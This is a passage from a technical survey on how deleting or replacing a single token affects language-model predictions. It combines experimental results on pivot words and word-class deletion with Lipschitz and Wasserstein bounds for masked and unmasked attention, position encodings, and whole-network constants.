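In one example, Qwen-3.5-4B had written that something was "completely safe and harmless" and was continuing a sentence that began "While they are not a". Its most probable next word was "complete", at 14.4 per cent. Deleting "and", 17 words earlier, lowered this to 8.5 per cent, and "significant" became the most probable, at 12.1 per cent. A shift of about six percentage points was enough to change the top prediction because the two candidates had been close.

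Jiang and colleagues call a word a pivot if deleting it changes the top prediction and the word actually generated matches the top prediction from before or after the deletion. Three co-authors examined 150 pivots that Qwen-3.5-4B itself had classified as irrelevant, and they rated 87 per cent of them unnecessary for that step of the reasoning.

Across five benchmarks, Qwen-3.5-4B also gave pivots more attention, on average 1.7 to 4.1 times the mean weight in the context, while other words received at most 0.75 times the mean. These multiples are the factor naₖ from the formula above, measured on words and averaged over layers. Even 4.1 times the mean is only about 4 per cent of the attention in a context of 100 words, but an average over layers can hide a single head that attends almost entirely to one word.

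The same researchers tested attention weight as a predictor by suppressing prompt tokens. They set the keys and values of the chosen tokens to zero, which removes their direct contribution but leaves every position in place. In one test they suppressed the 5 per cent of tokens that received the most attention from the model's response, and in another the 5 per cent that received the least. The table gives average accuracy on five benchmarks, in per cent.

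| Model | Unchanged prompt | Most-attended 5% suppressed | Least-attended 5% suppressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 67.5 | 66.8 | 68.7 |
| Qwen-3.5-9B | 76.2 | 74.2 | 76.1 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 69.9 | 68.9 | 70.1 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 78.5 | 67.9 | 77.2 |

Suppressing the most-attended tokens did more harm in all four models, as the formula suggests, but the damage was severe only in the largest. Measured influence predicted the harm much better than attention did. When Jiang and colleagues suppressed the one prompt word whose deletion most changed the probability of the whole response, the accuracy of Qwen-3.5-4B on school arithmetic fell from 72.3 to 44.2 per cent. That word was probably often a number needed to solve the problem. When they suppressed a randomly chosen candidate word instead, accuracy was 73.5 per cent.

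Deleting the start token is a more extreme case. Many models place a special token at the beginning of every text, and later tokens attend to it heavily. According to *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (2025), removing it greatly reduces performance in a model that always had it during training. *What Makes Position Zero Special?* (2026) found a change only in the shallowest layers. In deeper layers, attention still gathered on whichever token now came first. The formula for a fixed query can't predict this recovery, because another token takes over the role of the deleted one.

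Deleting one token can also reverse an answer when the candidates are not nearly tied. Clarke, Karn and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs*, gave OpenAI's gpt-5.2 yes-or-no questions from CLadder, a program that generates problems about cause and effect. They ran each full question 100 times, and each version with one token deleted another 100 times. On one question the model was right every time, but after they deleted "hard" from "hard-working" it was wrong almost every time. On a nearly identical question with different variable names, it was right in only 8 per cent of runs, and deleting any one of several tokens raised this to nearly 100 per cent.

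Here the probability of the correct answer changed by almost 1, the largest change possible. A model that reasons in words before it answers has many chances to amplify a small early difference. In the arithmetic experiment by Jiang and colleagues, suppressing one prompt word that Qwen-3.5-4B treated as irrelevant changed the final answer on 23 per cent of the questions where this was done. More of these changes corrected an error than introduced one.

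Clarke and colleagues plot individual questions of one type, so their results show how large a token's effect can be, but not how often such effects occur in ordinary prompts. Their larger deletions often had less effect. Removing the background conditions and the description of the causal graph, which the formal solution requires, lowered the accuracy of five frontier models by only 0.6 to 4.2 percentage points. When needed probabilities were missing, the models still scored 11 to 21 points above chance. Clarke and colleagues conclude that the models rely on superficial patterns in the generated questions, which would explain why deleting an incidental word can change the output more than deleting a number needed for the solution.

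### Deleting whole classes of words

Removing all function words, such as "the" and "and", measurably harms a model's performance, even though these words carry little meaning. Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Microscope*, tested four small open models from 2023 and 2024. In one of their benchmarks, BABILong, models answer questions about a few facts placed within up to 4,000 tokens of unrelated prose. Besides deleting words by rule, they had GPT-4o remove only the function words and punctuation that it classed as safe to delete. The table gives the accuracy in per cent.

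| Model | Original | No stopwords | No punctuation | No articles | GPT-4o's deletions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 42.0 | 33.4 | 37.7 | 38.6 | 38.7 |
| Mistral-7B | 37.3 | 32.4 | 32.2 | 36.8 | 31.2 |
| Llama-3-8B | 38.8 | 33.1 | 35.9 | 38.9 | 36.0 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 36.6 | 32.6 | 33.3 | 34.8 | 30.8 |

Stopwords are common function words, and lists of them often include "not", so some of the loss in the stopword column may reflect a real change in meaning. A change in meaning can't easily explain the losses in the last column. For Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-1.5B, the supposedly safe deletions caused a larger loss than removing every stopword. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, every kind of deletion lowered the accuracy of all four models. Llama-3-8B, for example, scored 43.0 per cent on the original questions, 40.3 per cent after GPT-4o's deletions and 36.5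 per cent without stopwords.

Razzhigaev and colleagues offer an explanation based on what the token vectors contain. They trained a network to reconstruct the preceding text from a single token's vectors. Determiners, prepositions and punctuation marks gave the best reconstructions, and nouns were among the worst. So after the first layer, the value vₖ at a comma's position may contain information from many earlier words, and deleting the comma removes a place where the model would have collected it.

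Position also matters. In *Function Words as Statistical Cues for Language Learning* (2026), deleting function words lowered accuracy on a grammar test more than masking them did.

Studies of older models suggested that even content words were often dispensable. In 2021 and 2022, Aarne Talman and co-workers deleted all the nouns or all the verbs from standard language tests, and BERT-generation models kept much of their accuracy. In *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026) repeated the experiments with eight large language models and measured how much of its advantage over random guessing each model kept. The main task is to decide whether the second of two sentences follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither.

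When nouns were deleted, the seven language models that answered directly kept 36 to 70 per cent of this advantage on MNLI, an older collection of such sentence pairs. They kept only 14 to 29 per cent on ANLI, for which annotators wrote second sentences meant to fool strong models. Grok 4.7, which reasons before it answers, kept similar shares on both, 43 per cent on MNLI and 38 per cent on ANLI. When verbs were deleted instead, the seven models kept more of the advantage, 50 to 79 per cent on MNLI and 47 to 64 per cent on ANLI. Model size made little difference. With nouns deleted, OLMo 3 kept 68 per cent on MNLI with 7 billion parameters and 70 per cent with 32 billion.

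Talman and Chatzikyriakidis attribute the difference between the collections to cues in the wording of MNLI, such as negation words in sentences that contradict the sentence they are paired with. To exclude memorised answers, they built a set of 368 new pairs from recent Wikipedia text. For 316 of them, two language models that were not being tested wrote the second sentence, either in the MNLI style or without its cues. When nouns were deleted, all eight tested models kept more of their performance on pairs in the MNLI style than on pairs without the cues. When the function words that carry the cues were deleted instead, the advantage reversed.

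They also found that deletion can push a model's answers towards a single label. Without nouns, DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave the same answer to 87 per cent of the MNLI pairs, up from 52 per cent. Its raw answers kept only 22 per cent of its advantage over guessing, but the figure rose to 49 per cent when the researchers subtracted each label's average score over all the pairs. Much of the apparent loss was therefore a shift in the scores shared by all the pairs, and the differences between pairs still held information about the correct label.

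## Word positions and masked attention

Attention by itself ignores word order, so models encode it separately. Some add a position vector to each token vector, while others make the attention scores depend on the distance between tokens. Models that generate text also prevent each token from attending to later ones. Each of these choices changes the effect of deleting a token.

### Position vectors added to the tokens

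BERT and GPT-2 add a position vector pᵢ to the vector of the i-th token before the first layer. Meyer, Michelessa and colleagues (2025), in *Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers*, note that these vectors can be treated as part of the input, so bounds on attention still apply. But they change the distance between the original text and the text with token k deleted, because every later token moves one position earlier and gets a different position vector.

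The edit has two steps. The first removes token k and leaves all the other vectors as they are, which costs D/n as before, with D now measured between vectors that include their positions. The second replaces pⱼ with pⱼ₋₁ for every later token j, each of which has mass 1/(n − 1). By the triangle inequality,

W1 ≤ D/n + (|pₖ₊₁ − pₖ| + … + |pₙ − pₙ₋₁|) / (n − 1)

If all steps between neighbouring position vectors have length h, the extra term is h(n − k)/(n − 1). This is h for the first token, about h/2 for a middle token and zero for the last. The original 2017 transformer built its position vectors from sine and cosine waves, which makes all the steps equal in length. When these vectors have 768 entries, each vector has length 19.6 and each step has length about 4.5.

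The distance itself can also stay large, for example when a text alternates between two words. Suppose each token has two coordinates. The first is 0 for one word and 10 for the other, and the second is the position vector, 0 at odd positions and 1 at even ones. If the text has an even number of tokens, half of its mass is at (0, 0) and half at (10, 1). Deleting the first token puts all the mass at (10, 0) and (0, 1). All the mass has to move at least 1, so W1 is at least 1 however long the text is.

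Other texts are less sensitive. If a text repeats a single word, deleting a token has the same effect as removing the last vector, and the distance shrinks like 1/n when the position vectors are bounded. In ordinary prose, common words recur at many positions, so the optimal plan can sometimes match one occurrence with another and avoid part of the distance the shift adds.

### Rotary positions

Many newer models, including the Llama and Qwen families, use rotary encoding, which leaves the token vectors unchanged. It splits each query and key into pairs of entries, treats each pair as a point in the plane, and rotates the point by an angle proportional to the token's position. The rotations affect the dot product of two points only through the difference between the rotation angles, so position affects the score between two tokens only through their offset, the number of positions between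 them.

When "old" is deleted from "The old bridge is safe", the offsets change as follows.

| Pair | Offset before | Offset after |
|---|---|---|
| The, bridge | 2 | 1 |
| The, is | 3 | 2 |
| The, safe | 4 | 3 |
| bridge, is | 1 | 1 |
| bridge, safe | 2 | 2 |
| is, safe | 1 | 1 |

Deleting token k of n changes the offsets only between tokens on opposite sides of the gap. There are (k − 1)(n − k) such pairs, so deleting the first or last token changes no offsets. Otherwise, the last token has a new offset to each of the k − 1 tokens before the gap, so a late deletion alters more of the last token's scores than an early one. With added position vectors, an early deletion shifts more tokens than a late one.

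Changing the offset between a query and a key by one position can change their dot product a lot or hardly at all, depending on how fast each pair of entries rotates. Suppose the query and key each have length 2 in one pair and point the same way before rotation. If the pair turns by one radian per position, it contributes 4 cos 2 = −1.66 to the dot product at offset 2 and 4 cos 1 = 2.16 at offset 1. If it turns by 0.01 radians per position, its contribution changes by only 0.0006 between the same two offsets.

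Theorem 14 as stated does not cover rotary attention. "Dog bites man" and "man bites dog" contain the same words, so the W1 distance between them is 0. With rotary attention their outputs can still differ, which is impossible for a Lipschitz map. Each word's position has to be part of the input distribution.

Rotary encoding also gives a model less information about position than added vectors do. In a text that repeats one token, all the values are equal, so their average is the same whatever the attention weights are. Furuya, de Hoop and Peyré (2026), in *Universality and Generalization of Causal Transformers Across Context Lengths*, prove that a model with positions only in its attention scores has a worst-case error of at least 1/2 when computing a token's position as a fraction of the text's length, even if it is given that length.

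### Masked attention

In masked attention, token i gets the same output that ordinary attention would give it if the text ended at that token. Kim and colleagues describe the usual method, which sets the scores of all later tokens to minus infinity so that their attention weights are zero.

Deleting token k therefore leaves the outputs of tokens 1 to k − 1 unchanged. This holds at every layer, because the next layer's inputs at those positions are also unchanged, and with either kind of position encoding, because earlier tokens keep their position numbers. In the example, deleting "old" can't affect the output for "The", and deleting "safe" can't affect the outputs for the other four words.

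Deleting a token can change the outputs after it, and an early token can affect more of them. If all attention scores are equal, the first token in a text of n tokens supplies half of the second output, a third of the third and 1/n of the last. Huan and Yuan (2026), in *An Adjoint-Sensitivity Framework for Lost-in-the-Middle Phenomena in Causal Residual Transformers*, study the limit of very long texts, where masked attention resembles replacing each value with the average of all values up to that point. They conclude that masking can amplify sensitivity to early positions but does not by itself explain why models often use the middle of a long text less well than its beginning and end.

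### A distance that compares equal positions

Castin and colleagues extend the distribution view to masked attention by giving each token a position coordinate between 0 and 1. A text becomes a distribution with mass 1/n at each pair (sᵢ, xᵢ), where the positions s₁, …, sₙ increase. The output at position s averages only over the mass at positions up to s.

The ordinary Wasserstein distance between such distributions does not work well, because moving mass between neighbouring positions adds very little to it. Suppose a text of 1,000 tokens has positions 1/1,000 apart and begins with the tokens 0 and 1. Swapping these two moves the text by at most 0.000002 in W1, since two masses of 1/1,000 each travel 1/1,000. But the first token attends only to itself, so with V = 1 the first output changes from 0 to 1. Castin, Ablin and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Perspective on the Dynamics of Deep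 Transformers*, note that no Lipschitz bound in W2 can hold for a single masked output, even when the token vectors are bounded and both texts use the same positions.

The 2024 paper therefore uses a distance dₚ that allows mass to move only between token vectors at the same position. The position marginal θ of a text is the distribution of its mass over positions alone, and μₛ is the distribution of its token vectors at position s. If μ and ν have the same position marginal, then

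dₚ(μ, ν) = ( ∫ Wₚ(μₛ, νₛ)ᵖ dθ(s) )^(1/p)

where Wₚ averages the p-th powers of distances and takes the p-th root. If their position marginals differ, dₚ is infinite.

For two texts X and Y with n tokens at the same positions, each position holds one token, and the formula reduces to

dₚ(X, Y) = ( (|x₁ − y₁|ᵖ + … + |xₙ − yₙ|ᵖ) / n )^(1/p)

"Dog bites man" and "man bites dog" are now two thirds of the distance between "dog" and "man" apart in d₁, instead of zero.

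### Theorem 4.4

Theorem 4.4 of the 2024 paper states that masked attention Fᵐ on token vectors of length at most R satisfies

dₚ(Fᵐ(μ), Fᵐ(ν)) ≤ ‖V‖ (1 + 3‖A‖R²) exp(2‖A‖R²) · dₚ(μ, ν)

for every p ≥ 1. Here A is the matrix KᵀQ/√k, and ‖V‖ and ‖A‖ are the norms of the two matrices. The paper gives the same constant for unmasked attention in W2. The factor (1 + 2‖A‖R²) exp(2‖A‖R²) is the corrected factor for a change of context in Proposition 18, applied to vectors in a ball of radius R. The remaining ‖A‖R² allows for the movement of the query.

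However, the constant is too small for masked attention. Let A = 0 and V = 1, so that each output is the plain average of the tokens so far and the stated constant is 1. Changing the text from 0, 0 to 1, 0 moves the input by 1/2 in d₁. The outputs change from 0, 0 to 1, 1/2, which is a distance of 3/4. The ratio is therefore 1.5. In the last step of the proof, Castin and co-workers bound the change in the output at position s by the difference between the two texts at s alone, although that output depends on every token up to s.

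With n tokens, the same change to the first token gives a ratio of

1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n

which is about 7.5 for 1,000 tokens and grows like the logarithm of n. Multiplying the stated constant by this sum gives a valid bound for p = 1, but one that depends on the length of the text. For p = 2, doubling the stated constant is enough at any length. This follows from Hardy's inequality, which says that replacing a sequence by its running averages at most doubles the square root of its sum of squares. A mean-field bound for masked attention therefore exists in d₂ but not in d₁.

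The 2025 paper by Castin and colleagues gives a bound of the right form for a single output. The bound divides d₁ by the share of the text's mass at positions up to that output, and the paper shows that it is sharp up to a constant factor. For the first of n tokens the share is 1/n, so the bound is n times as large as for the last token. Their stability theorem for deep stacks of masked attention therefore requires some mass at position 0, and its constant depends on how much mass is there.

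### Why the theorem cannot handle a deletion

A text of five tokens has a mass of 1/5 at each of five positions, and a text of four has 1/4 at each of four. No choice of positions makes these marginals equal, so the distance dₚ between a text and the same text without one token is always infinite. Theorem 4.4 therefore does not limit how far the output can move, even with a corrected constant.

Theorem 14 bounds the effect of a deletion, but only for attention without a mask. The bound for masked attention does not cover deletions, so neither bound limits how far a deletion can move the output of a model that generates text.

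The output doesn't necessarily move far when the distance is infinite. If the scores and values of the other tokens stay the same, the exact deletion formula still holds for each output after the gap, with attention weights taken over the tokens up to that point. But there is no bound in terms of the distance between the texts.

### Replacing the token instead of deleting it

One way around the problem is to replace the token with a neutral one, such as a blank or a mask token, and keep the length the same. Every other token then keeps its position. If z is the vector of the neutral token, the cost is

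d₁ = |xₖ − z| / n

In d₂, the cost is |xₖ − z|/√n.

For p = 1, the logarithmic factor matters mainly when the replaced token comes early. With equal scores and V = 1, replacing token k of n moves the outputs by an average of d₁ times the sum 1/k + … + 1/n. In a text of 1,000 tokens, this sum is 7.5 for the first token, 0.69 for the 500th and 0.001 for the last.

A bound on the average output is not much use for a model's answer, though, because the last of n outputs has only 1/n of the mass. It could move n times as far as the average. The bound for a single output is better here. All the mass lies at or before the last position, so if the replaced token is not the last one, the final output of one layer moves by at most

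‖V‖ (1 + 2‖A‖R²) exp(2‖A‖R²) · |xₖ − z| / n

This has no logarithmic factor, and it shrinks as the text grows.

Replacing a token with a neutral one differs from deleting it, because the neutral token still receives attention. Suppose all scores are equal and the token values are 0, 1 and 2, so the attention output is their average, 1. Deleting the 2 lowers the output to 0.5, while replacing it with 0 lowers the output to 0.33. The two edits give the same output only if the neutral token's value equals the weighted average of the other values. That average depends on the query and the head, so no fixed token can match deletion for all of them.

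### Prompts of any length

Meyer and colleagues used the new distance in their 2025 paper on prompt tuning, which adapts a model by placing trained vectors in front of the input without changing the model's weights. They asked how many input-output pairs a model can memorise from such a prompt. To answer this, they covered the space of possible prompts with small balls. By the Lipschitz property, all prompts in one ball give nearly the same outputs, so the number of balls limits how many clearly different outputs the model can produce.

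For prompts of a fixed length, the paper proves that the number of pairs can grow at most in proportion to that length, with or without masked attention. A second theorem covers prompts of any length, represented as distributions, and gives a limit on memory that does not depend on length. It is stated for unmasked attention, and the paper describes the extension to masked attention as straightforward.

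Under dₚ, prompts of different lengths are infinitely far apart, so no ball of finite radius contains prompts of two different lengths. Covering prompts of every length therefore takes infinitely many such balls, and the Lipschitz bound in dₚ can't give the limit. An extension would need a distance that stays finite when the length changes, and a Lipschitz bound for that distance.

Furuya and colleagues introduced a distance of this kind in 2026. They place token xⱼ of an n-token text at position j/n and represent the first i tokens as i equal masses, one at each pair (xⱼ, j/n). In its simplest form, their distance is equivalent to W1 between two such distributions plus the distance between their last token-position pairs. It again allows mass to move between positions, so both texts can have any length.

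If the token vectors are bounded, deleting one token changes the input by a distance that shrinks like 1/n. Removing token k contributes the average distance from (xₖ, k/n) to the other pairs, divided by n. Rescaling the positions to the new length then moves the remaining tokens by at most 1/(2(n − 1)) on average. If the deleted token is not the last, the final token stays at position 1 and adds nothing to the total.

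The difficulty with swapped neighbours remains, and Furuya and co-workers avoid it by assuming that token vectors vary smoothly along the text. Tokens separated by a small fraction of the text must have similar vectors, and the same limit on their difference applies to texts of every length. A longer input then samples the same signal more finely, as when a weather station takes readings more often. Adding or deleting a word does more than change how finely the signal is sampled, so it is not this kind of change.

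They tested the assumption by measuring the largest difference between vectors at each separation and fitting a power law to its growth. For weather recordings encoded by a time-series model, the exponent was 0.17 when the encoded segments did not overlap and 0.34 when they did. For the input vectors of BigBird, a transformer for long documents, it was between 0.011 and 0.013 on seven text sources. At an exponent of 0.012, halving the separation reduces the largest difference by less than 1 per cent, so the largest jumps between neighbouring words are almost as big as those between distant ones. The vectors became only slightly smoother in BigBird's middle layers, where the exponent rose to about 0.03, and it rose by the same amount when the researchers shuffled the input.

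## How large the constants are in real models

A mean-field bound uses one constant for texts of every length, but that constant may be too large to be useful. Castin and colleagues proved two bounds for attention without a mask. The first is moderate but compares only texts of equal length. The second also covers deletions and insertions, but it grows exponentially with the squared norm of the token vectors.

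### Two bounds for unmasked attention

Theorem 3.3 of the 2024 paper measures the distance between two n-token texts by adding up the squared distances between tokens in the same place and taking the square root. If no token vector is longer than R, the Lipschitz constant of attention is at most

√3 · ‖V‖ · √(‖A‖²R⁴(4n + 1) + n)

As in the masked case, V is the value matrix and A = KᵀQ/√k. The attention score between two tokens is at most ‖A‖R². The Lipschitz bound grows like √n.

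Theorem 3.5, the mean-field bound, measures distance by W2 and has the same constant as the theorem for masked attention:

‖V‖ (1 + 3‖A‖R²) exp(2‖A‖R²)

The table compares the two for texts of 100 tokens with ‖V‖ = 1.

| Bound | Edits it covers directly | ‖A‖R² = 1 | ‖A‖R² = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theorem 3.3 | Replacements | 38.8 | 347 |
| Theorem 3.5 | Replacements, deletions and insertions | 29.6 | 1.5 × 10¹⁰ |

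The mean-field bound is the tighter of the two when scores are small, but it is more than 40 million times larger than the other when scores can reach 10. It is also the only one that applies directly to a deletion.

The bound in Theorem 3.3 can also be tightened by replacing 4n + 1 with the n + 1 that its proof gives, which lowers the two values to 24.6 and 175. Combining the three terms of the proof with the triangle inequality gives a still smaller bound, ‖V‖(√n + ‖A‖R²(√n + 1)), which lowers the values to 21 and 120.

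Repeating both texts to a common length avoids the exponential. For texts of 100 and 99 tokens, this length is 9,900, and Theorem 3.3 gives a constant of 385 for the first example and about 3,450 for the second. The second constant is far below 1.5 × 10¹⁰ but still too large to be informative. Deleting one of 100 tokens can move the text by up to 0.2R in W2, so the bound on how far the output moves can reach 3,450 × 0.2R = 690R. If V leaves vectors unchanged, all outputs lie in a ball of radius R and can't be more than 2R apart. The constant also grows in proportion to n, while the W2 distance for a deletion may shrink only like 1/√n, so the bound can grow as texts get longer.

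The factor √n comes from adding up the changes in all n outputs, whereas a model's answer usually depends on one of them. In their proof, Castin and colleagues bound each output separately before they add. Their inequality implies that replacing one token moves the output for any other token by at most

‖V‖ (1 + ‖A‖R²) · distance between the old and new vectors

This holds at every length, with or without a mask. The factor is 2 in the first example and 11 in the second. The mean-field bound for a single output has a factor of 1/n but keeps the exponential, so in the second example it is the smaller of the two only for texts of more than 900 million tokens. Theory therefore gives a moderate constant for replacements. No comparable bound follows for a deletion, because the argument relies on a straight line from the old vector to the new one, and a deleted token has no new vector.

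### One token against all the others

Some inputs do reach growth of √n. Proposition 3.4 gives a lower bound for the case in which V leaves vectors unchanged. Let γ₁ and γₘ be the largest and smallest real eigenvalues of A. (An eigenvalue is the factor by which a matrix stretches a vector that it keeps on the same line.) Let γ be the larger of −γₘ and γ₁/8. The Lipschitz constant is then at least

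√(n − 1) / (1 + (n − 1) exp(−2γR²))

This bound comes from an input with one token at one point and the other n − 1 together at another. In one dimension, suppose A = −1, one token is at 2 and 99 tokens are at −2. Each of the 99 gives the lone token a score of 4 and each token in the group a score of −4, so 97 per cent of its attention goes to the lone token. If the lone token moves by 0.01, each of the 99 outputs moves by at least 0.0097. Their combined movement, measured by the Euclidean norm, is at least 0.096, or 9.6 times the movement of the input.

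If A has only positive eigenvalues, the lone token lies at distance R from zero and the others lie halfway between it and zero. The lone token still scores higher for them, but by a smaller margin, which explains the factor of 1/8.

A long text can also have a small constant. If all n tokens are identical and V again leaves vectors unchanged, the local Lipschitz constant is exactly 1 for any n.

The lower bound is at least √(n − 1)/2 when n is at most 1 + exp(2γR²). Castin and colleagues report that γR² is on the order of 10² to 10³ in trained BERT and GPT-2 models on real text. Even when γR² is 10², n can be as large as about 7 × 10⁸⁶ tokens, so every real text meets the condition.

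With the same figures, γR² = 100 and 100 tokens, Proposition 3.4 gives a lower bound of about 9.9 on the Lipschitz constant. The upper bound from Theorem 3.3 is at least 3,470, since ‖A‖ is at least γ. Both bounds grow at the same rate with sequence length, but the upper bound is roughly 350 times the lower one or more.

Proposition 3.6 concerns the exponential. For n near exp(2γR²) and large R, the constant is at least about

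(γR²/2) · exp(γR²)

The arrangement is the same, but the group is now large enough that its total weight matches the lone token's. The lone token has almost no mass but still gets half of the attention, so moving it changes the input very little in W2 and changes nearly every output. Any bound that holds at all lengths must therefore grow exponentially in R². With γR² = 100, however, the example needs 7 × 10⁸⁶ tokens. Castin and colleagues call the mean-field bound over-pessimistic for practical lengths and recommend Theorem 3.3 instead, which is reasonable advice for replacements.

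### Measurements on BERT and GPT-2

In 2024 the same researchers measured local Lipschitz constants in BERT, with and without masked attention, and in GPT-2, with either trained or random weights. They took text from *Alice in Wonderland* and from AG News, a collection of news articles. They cut ten separate extracts at each even length from 2 to 100 tokens, ran the model on each extract, and recorded the token vectors just before a chosen attention layer.

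The local constant is the norm of the layer's Jacobian, which has 76,800 rows and 76,800 columns for 100 tokens in BERT. Storing nearly six billion entries for every extract would be wasteful, so the norm was computed by power iteration. It starts with a small random change to the input, multiplies it by the Jacobian and then by the transposed Jacobian, rescales the result and repeats. The change gradually turns towards the direction that the layer stretches most, and the amount of stretching gives the norm. Each multiplication needs only a pass through the layer, not the full matrix.

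On real text, the constant grew roughly like n^(1/4) in BERT and in GPT-2 with random weights. At this rate, going from 10 to 100 tokens multiplies the constant by 1.8, compared with 3.2 if it grew like √n.

After a direct search for the most sensitive inputs gave poor results, they also built inputs with one token set against the rest, as in Proposition 3.4. On these inputs the constant grew like √n. For the two BERT models, the constructed vectors were about as long as those from real text, 15.5 and 21.5. For GPT-2 with random weights, they needed vectors of length 100, compared with 27.7 on real text, because shorter vectors gave slower growth.

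In trained GPT-2, by contrast, the constant could grow faster than √n. Theorem 3.3 doesn't rule this out because it holds R fixed, whereas the average length of trained GPT-2's token vectors varied with the length of the text, even after layer normalisation. Castin and colleagues attribute this variation to GPT-2's learned position vectors.

These experiments covered single layers of small models, on texts of at most 100 tokens, with very small changes to the vectors. Replacing a word changes the vectors much more, so a local constant does not determine its effect.

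### Bounds that use the attention weights

Theorem 3.3 has to cover every pattern of attention that vectors of length R can produce. Yudin, Kudriashov and colleagues (2025), in *Pay Attention to Attention Distribution*, bound the local constant using the weights that a head actually computes for an input:

‖V‖ · (‖P‖ + 2‖A‖ · ‖X‖² · maxᵢ ‖M(pᵢ)‖)

P is the matrix of attention weights, and its row pᵢ holds the weights that token i gives. X is the matrix whose rows are the token vectors. M(p) is the Jacobian of softmax, and its norm is the maximum rate at which the weights can change with the scores. If p₁ and p₂ are the largest and second-largest weights in a row, this norm is at most p₁(1 − p₁ + p₂). The table gives some values for 100 tokens.

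| Attention weights in the row | Upper bound on the norm of M |
|---|---|
| 0.5 on each of two tokens | 0.5 |
| 0.9 on one token, the rest spread evenly | 0.091 |
| 0.01 on every token | 0.01 |
| 1 on one token | 0 |

Attention is most sensitive when a head splits its weight equally between two tokens. A head that attends almost entirely to one token, or evenly to all of them, barely changes its weights when the scores change slightly.

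For a text of n identical tokens, the new bound is ‖V‖(1 + 2‖A‖R²) at every length, while the bound in Theorem 3.3 grows like √n. The new bound is not always smaller, since ‖X‖² can be as large as nR². Yudin and colleagues compared the bounds by running ViT-L, a transformer that treats an image as 196 tokens, on 5,000 photographs. Their bound was tighter than the earlier ones across all heads and layers.

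Trained language models reach the sensitive case. *Softmax is 1/2-Lipschitz* (2025) reports the largest ratio of change in weights to change in scores on questions from PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning, as 0.4999 in GPT-2 and 0.4995 in Qwen3. The theoretical maximum is 0.5. A ratio this high requires one token to hold about half of the weight.

The size of the scores also depends on A, which varies greatly between models. *Rank-Aware Spectral Bounds on Attention Logits for Stable Low-Precision Training* (2026) gives the norm of the product of the query and key matrices for each layer, before division by √k.

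| Model | Mean over layers | Smallest | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 83.1 | 55.8 | 483.9 |
| Mistral-7B | 4.9 | 2.4 | 46.8 |
| Llama-2-13B | 198.4 | 134.4 | 463.5 |
| Llama-2-70B | 584.2 | 264.6 | 1,786.1 |

Even Mistral-7B, which has the lowest values, is far outside the range where the mean-field bound is useful. Its queries have 128 entries, so the mean of 4.9 corresponds to an ‖A‖ of about 0.43 if we treat a layer as a single head. Its token vectors have 4,096 entries. If normalisation gives these entries a root mean square of 1, R² is 4,096 and ‖A‖R² is about 1,800. Learned scaling factors change this estimate, but with factors of 0.5 it would still be about 440. At 440, the exponential in Theorem 3.5 would have more than 380 digits.

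Direct measurements are harder in models of this size because the full Jacobian for 1,000 tokens with 4,096 entries each has about 1.7 × 10¹³ entries. *Chaos in reason* (2026), which studies how small disturbances grow while a language model reasons, avoids handling such a large matrix by computing Jacobians one component at a time. Power iteration would also avoid storing the matrix, though each step would still require a pass through the whole layer.

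### From one head to a whole network

A layer multiplies each head's output by that head's output matrix and adds the results. Kim and colleagues bound the layer's constant by multiplying each head's constant by the norm of its output matrix and summing the products. Twelve heads, each with a constant of 20 and an output matrix of norm 1, give a bound of 240. This sum assumes that all heads push the output in the same direction at once. If the twelve output matrices placed side by side also have norm 1, we can instead take the square root of the sum of the squared constants, which gives a bound of 69.

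The remaining parts of a layer add more factors. Most current models normalise the token vectors before each step and then add the result of the step to its unnormalised input. For such a layer, *Exact Attention Sensitivity and the Geometry of Transformer Stability* (2026) derives the bound

(1 + L_N · L_A)(1 + L_N · L_F)

where L_N, L_A and L_F are the constants of normalisation, attention and the feed-forward network. Each 1 comes from a residual connection. For a feed-forward network with two matrices and the common ReLU function between them, which replaces negative numbers with zero, L_F is at most the product of the norms of the matrices.

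If L_N = 1, L_A = 20 and L_F = 10, the bound for one layer is 231, and the product over twelve layers is about 2 × 10²⁸. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial on networks with known Lipschitz constants, calls this kind of product overly pessimistic.

Residual connections are one reason the bound exceeds the true constant. The bound for each step is 1 plus the constant of the function whose output is added to the input, even when that output partly cancels the input. For example, if the function outputs −x/2, adding the input x leaves x/2, so the step's true constant is 1/2, but its bound is 3/2. Twelve layers have 24 such steps. If all of them behave this way, the true constant for the whole stack is about 0.00000006, while the product of the bounds is about 17,000.

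Layer normalisation causes a larger excess. It subtracts the mean of a vector's entries and divides by their standard deviation, so when the entries are almost equal, a tiny change in the vector can greatly change the output. If the small constant ε in the denominator has its usual value of 10⁻⁵ and there is no further scaling, the largest local constant is 1/√ε, or about 316. Setting L_N to 316 instead of 1 raises the twelve-layer product to about 4 × 10⁸⁷.

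Most vectors are far from this worst case. *Spectral Margins and Memory Routing in Looped Transformers* (2026) gives the example of (1, 2, 3) and (10, 20, 30), which become the same vector after normalisation if we ignore ε. The second vector has ten times the spread, so the same small disturbance changes its normalised form only a tenth as much. In a transformer that applies one block repeatedly, the researchers measured constants that ranged from 0.24 to 981 as they shrank the block's input. The constant multiplied by the smallest spread of any token stayed between 2.2 and 4.2.

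If a layer multiplies every vector by 10, the next normalisation removes the increase, but the product of the layer constants still includes the factor of 10. A tighter bound would have to track which vectors actually reach each layer.

### Whole transformers acting on distributions

Cole and colleagues treat an entire stack of attention layers, residual connections and feed-forward networks as one map between distributions. If all token vectors lie in a fixed ball, the map is Lipschitz in W1 at any depth. This result covers deletions and insertions for a whole unmasked transformer, but it proves only that the constant is finite. Even for a single attention layer, the constant can grow exponentially with the squared radius of the ball.

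If token vectors may be arbitrarily long but long ones are sufficiently rare, Cole and co-workers prove a weaker property, Hölder continuity:

W1 between outputs ≤ C · (W1 between inputs)ʰ

The exponent h lies between 0 and 1. When h is small, even a tiny distance between inputs permits a sizeable distance between outputs.

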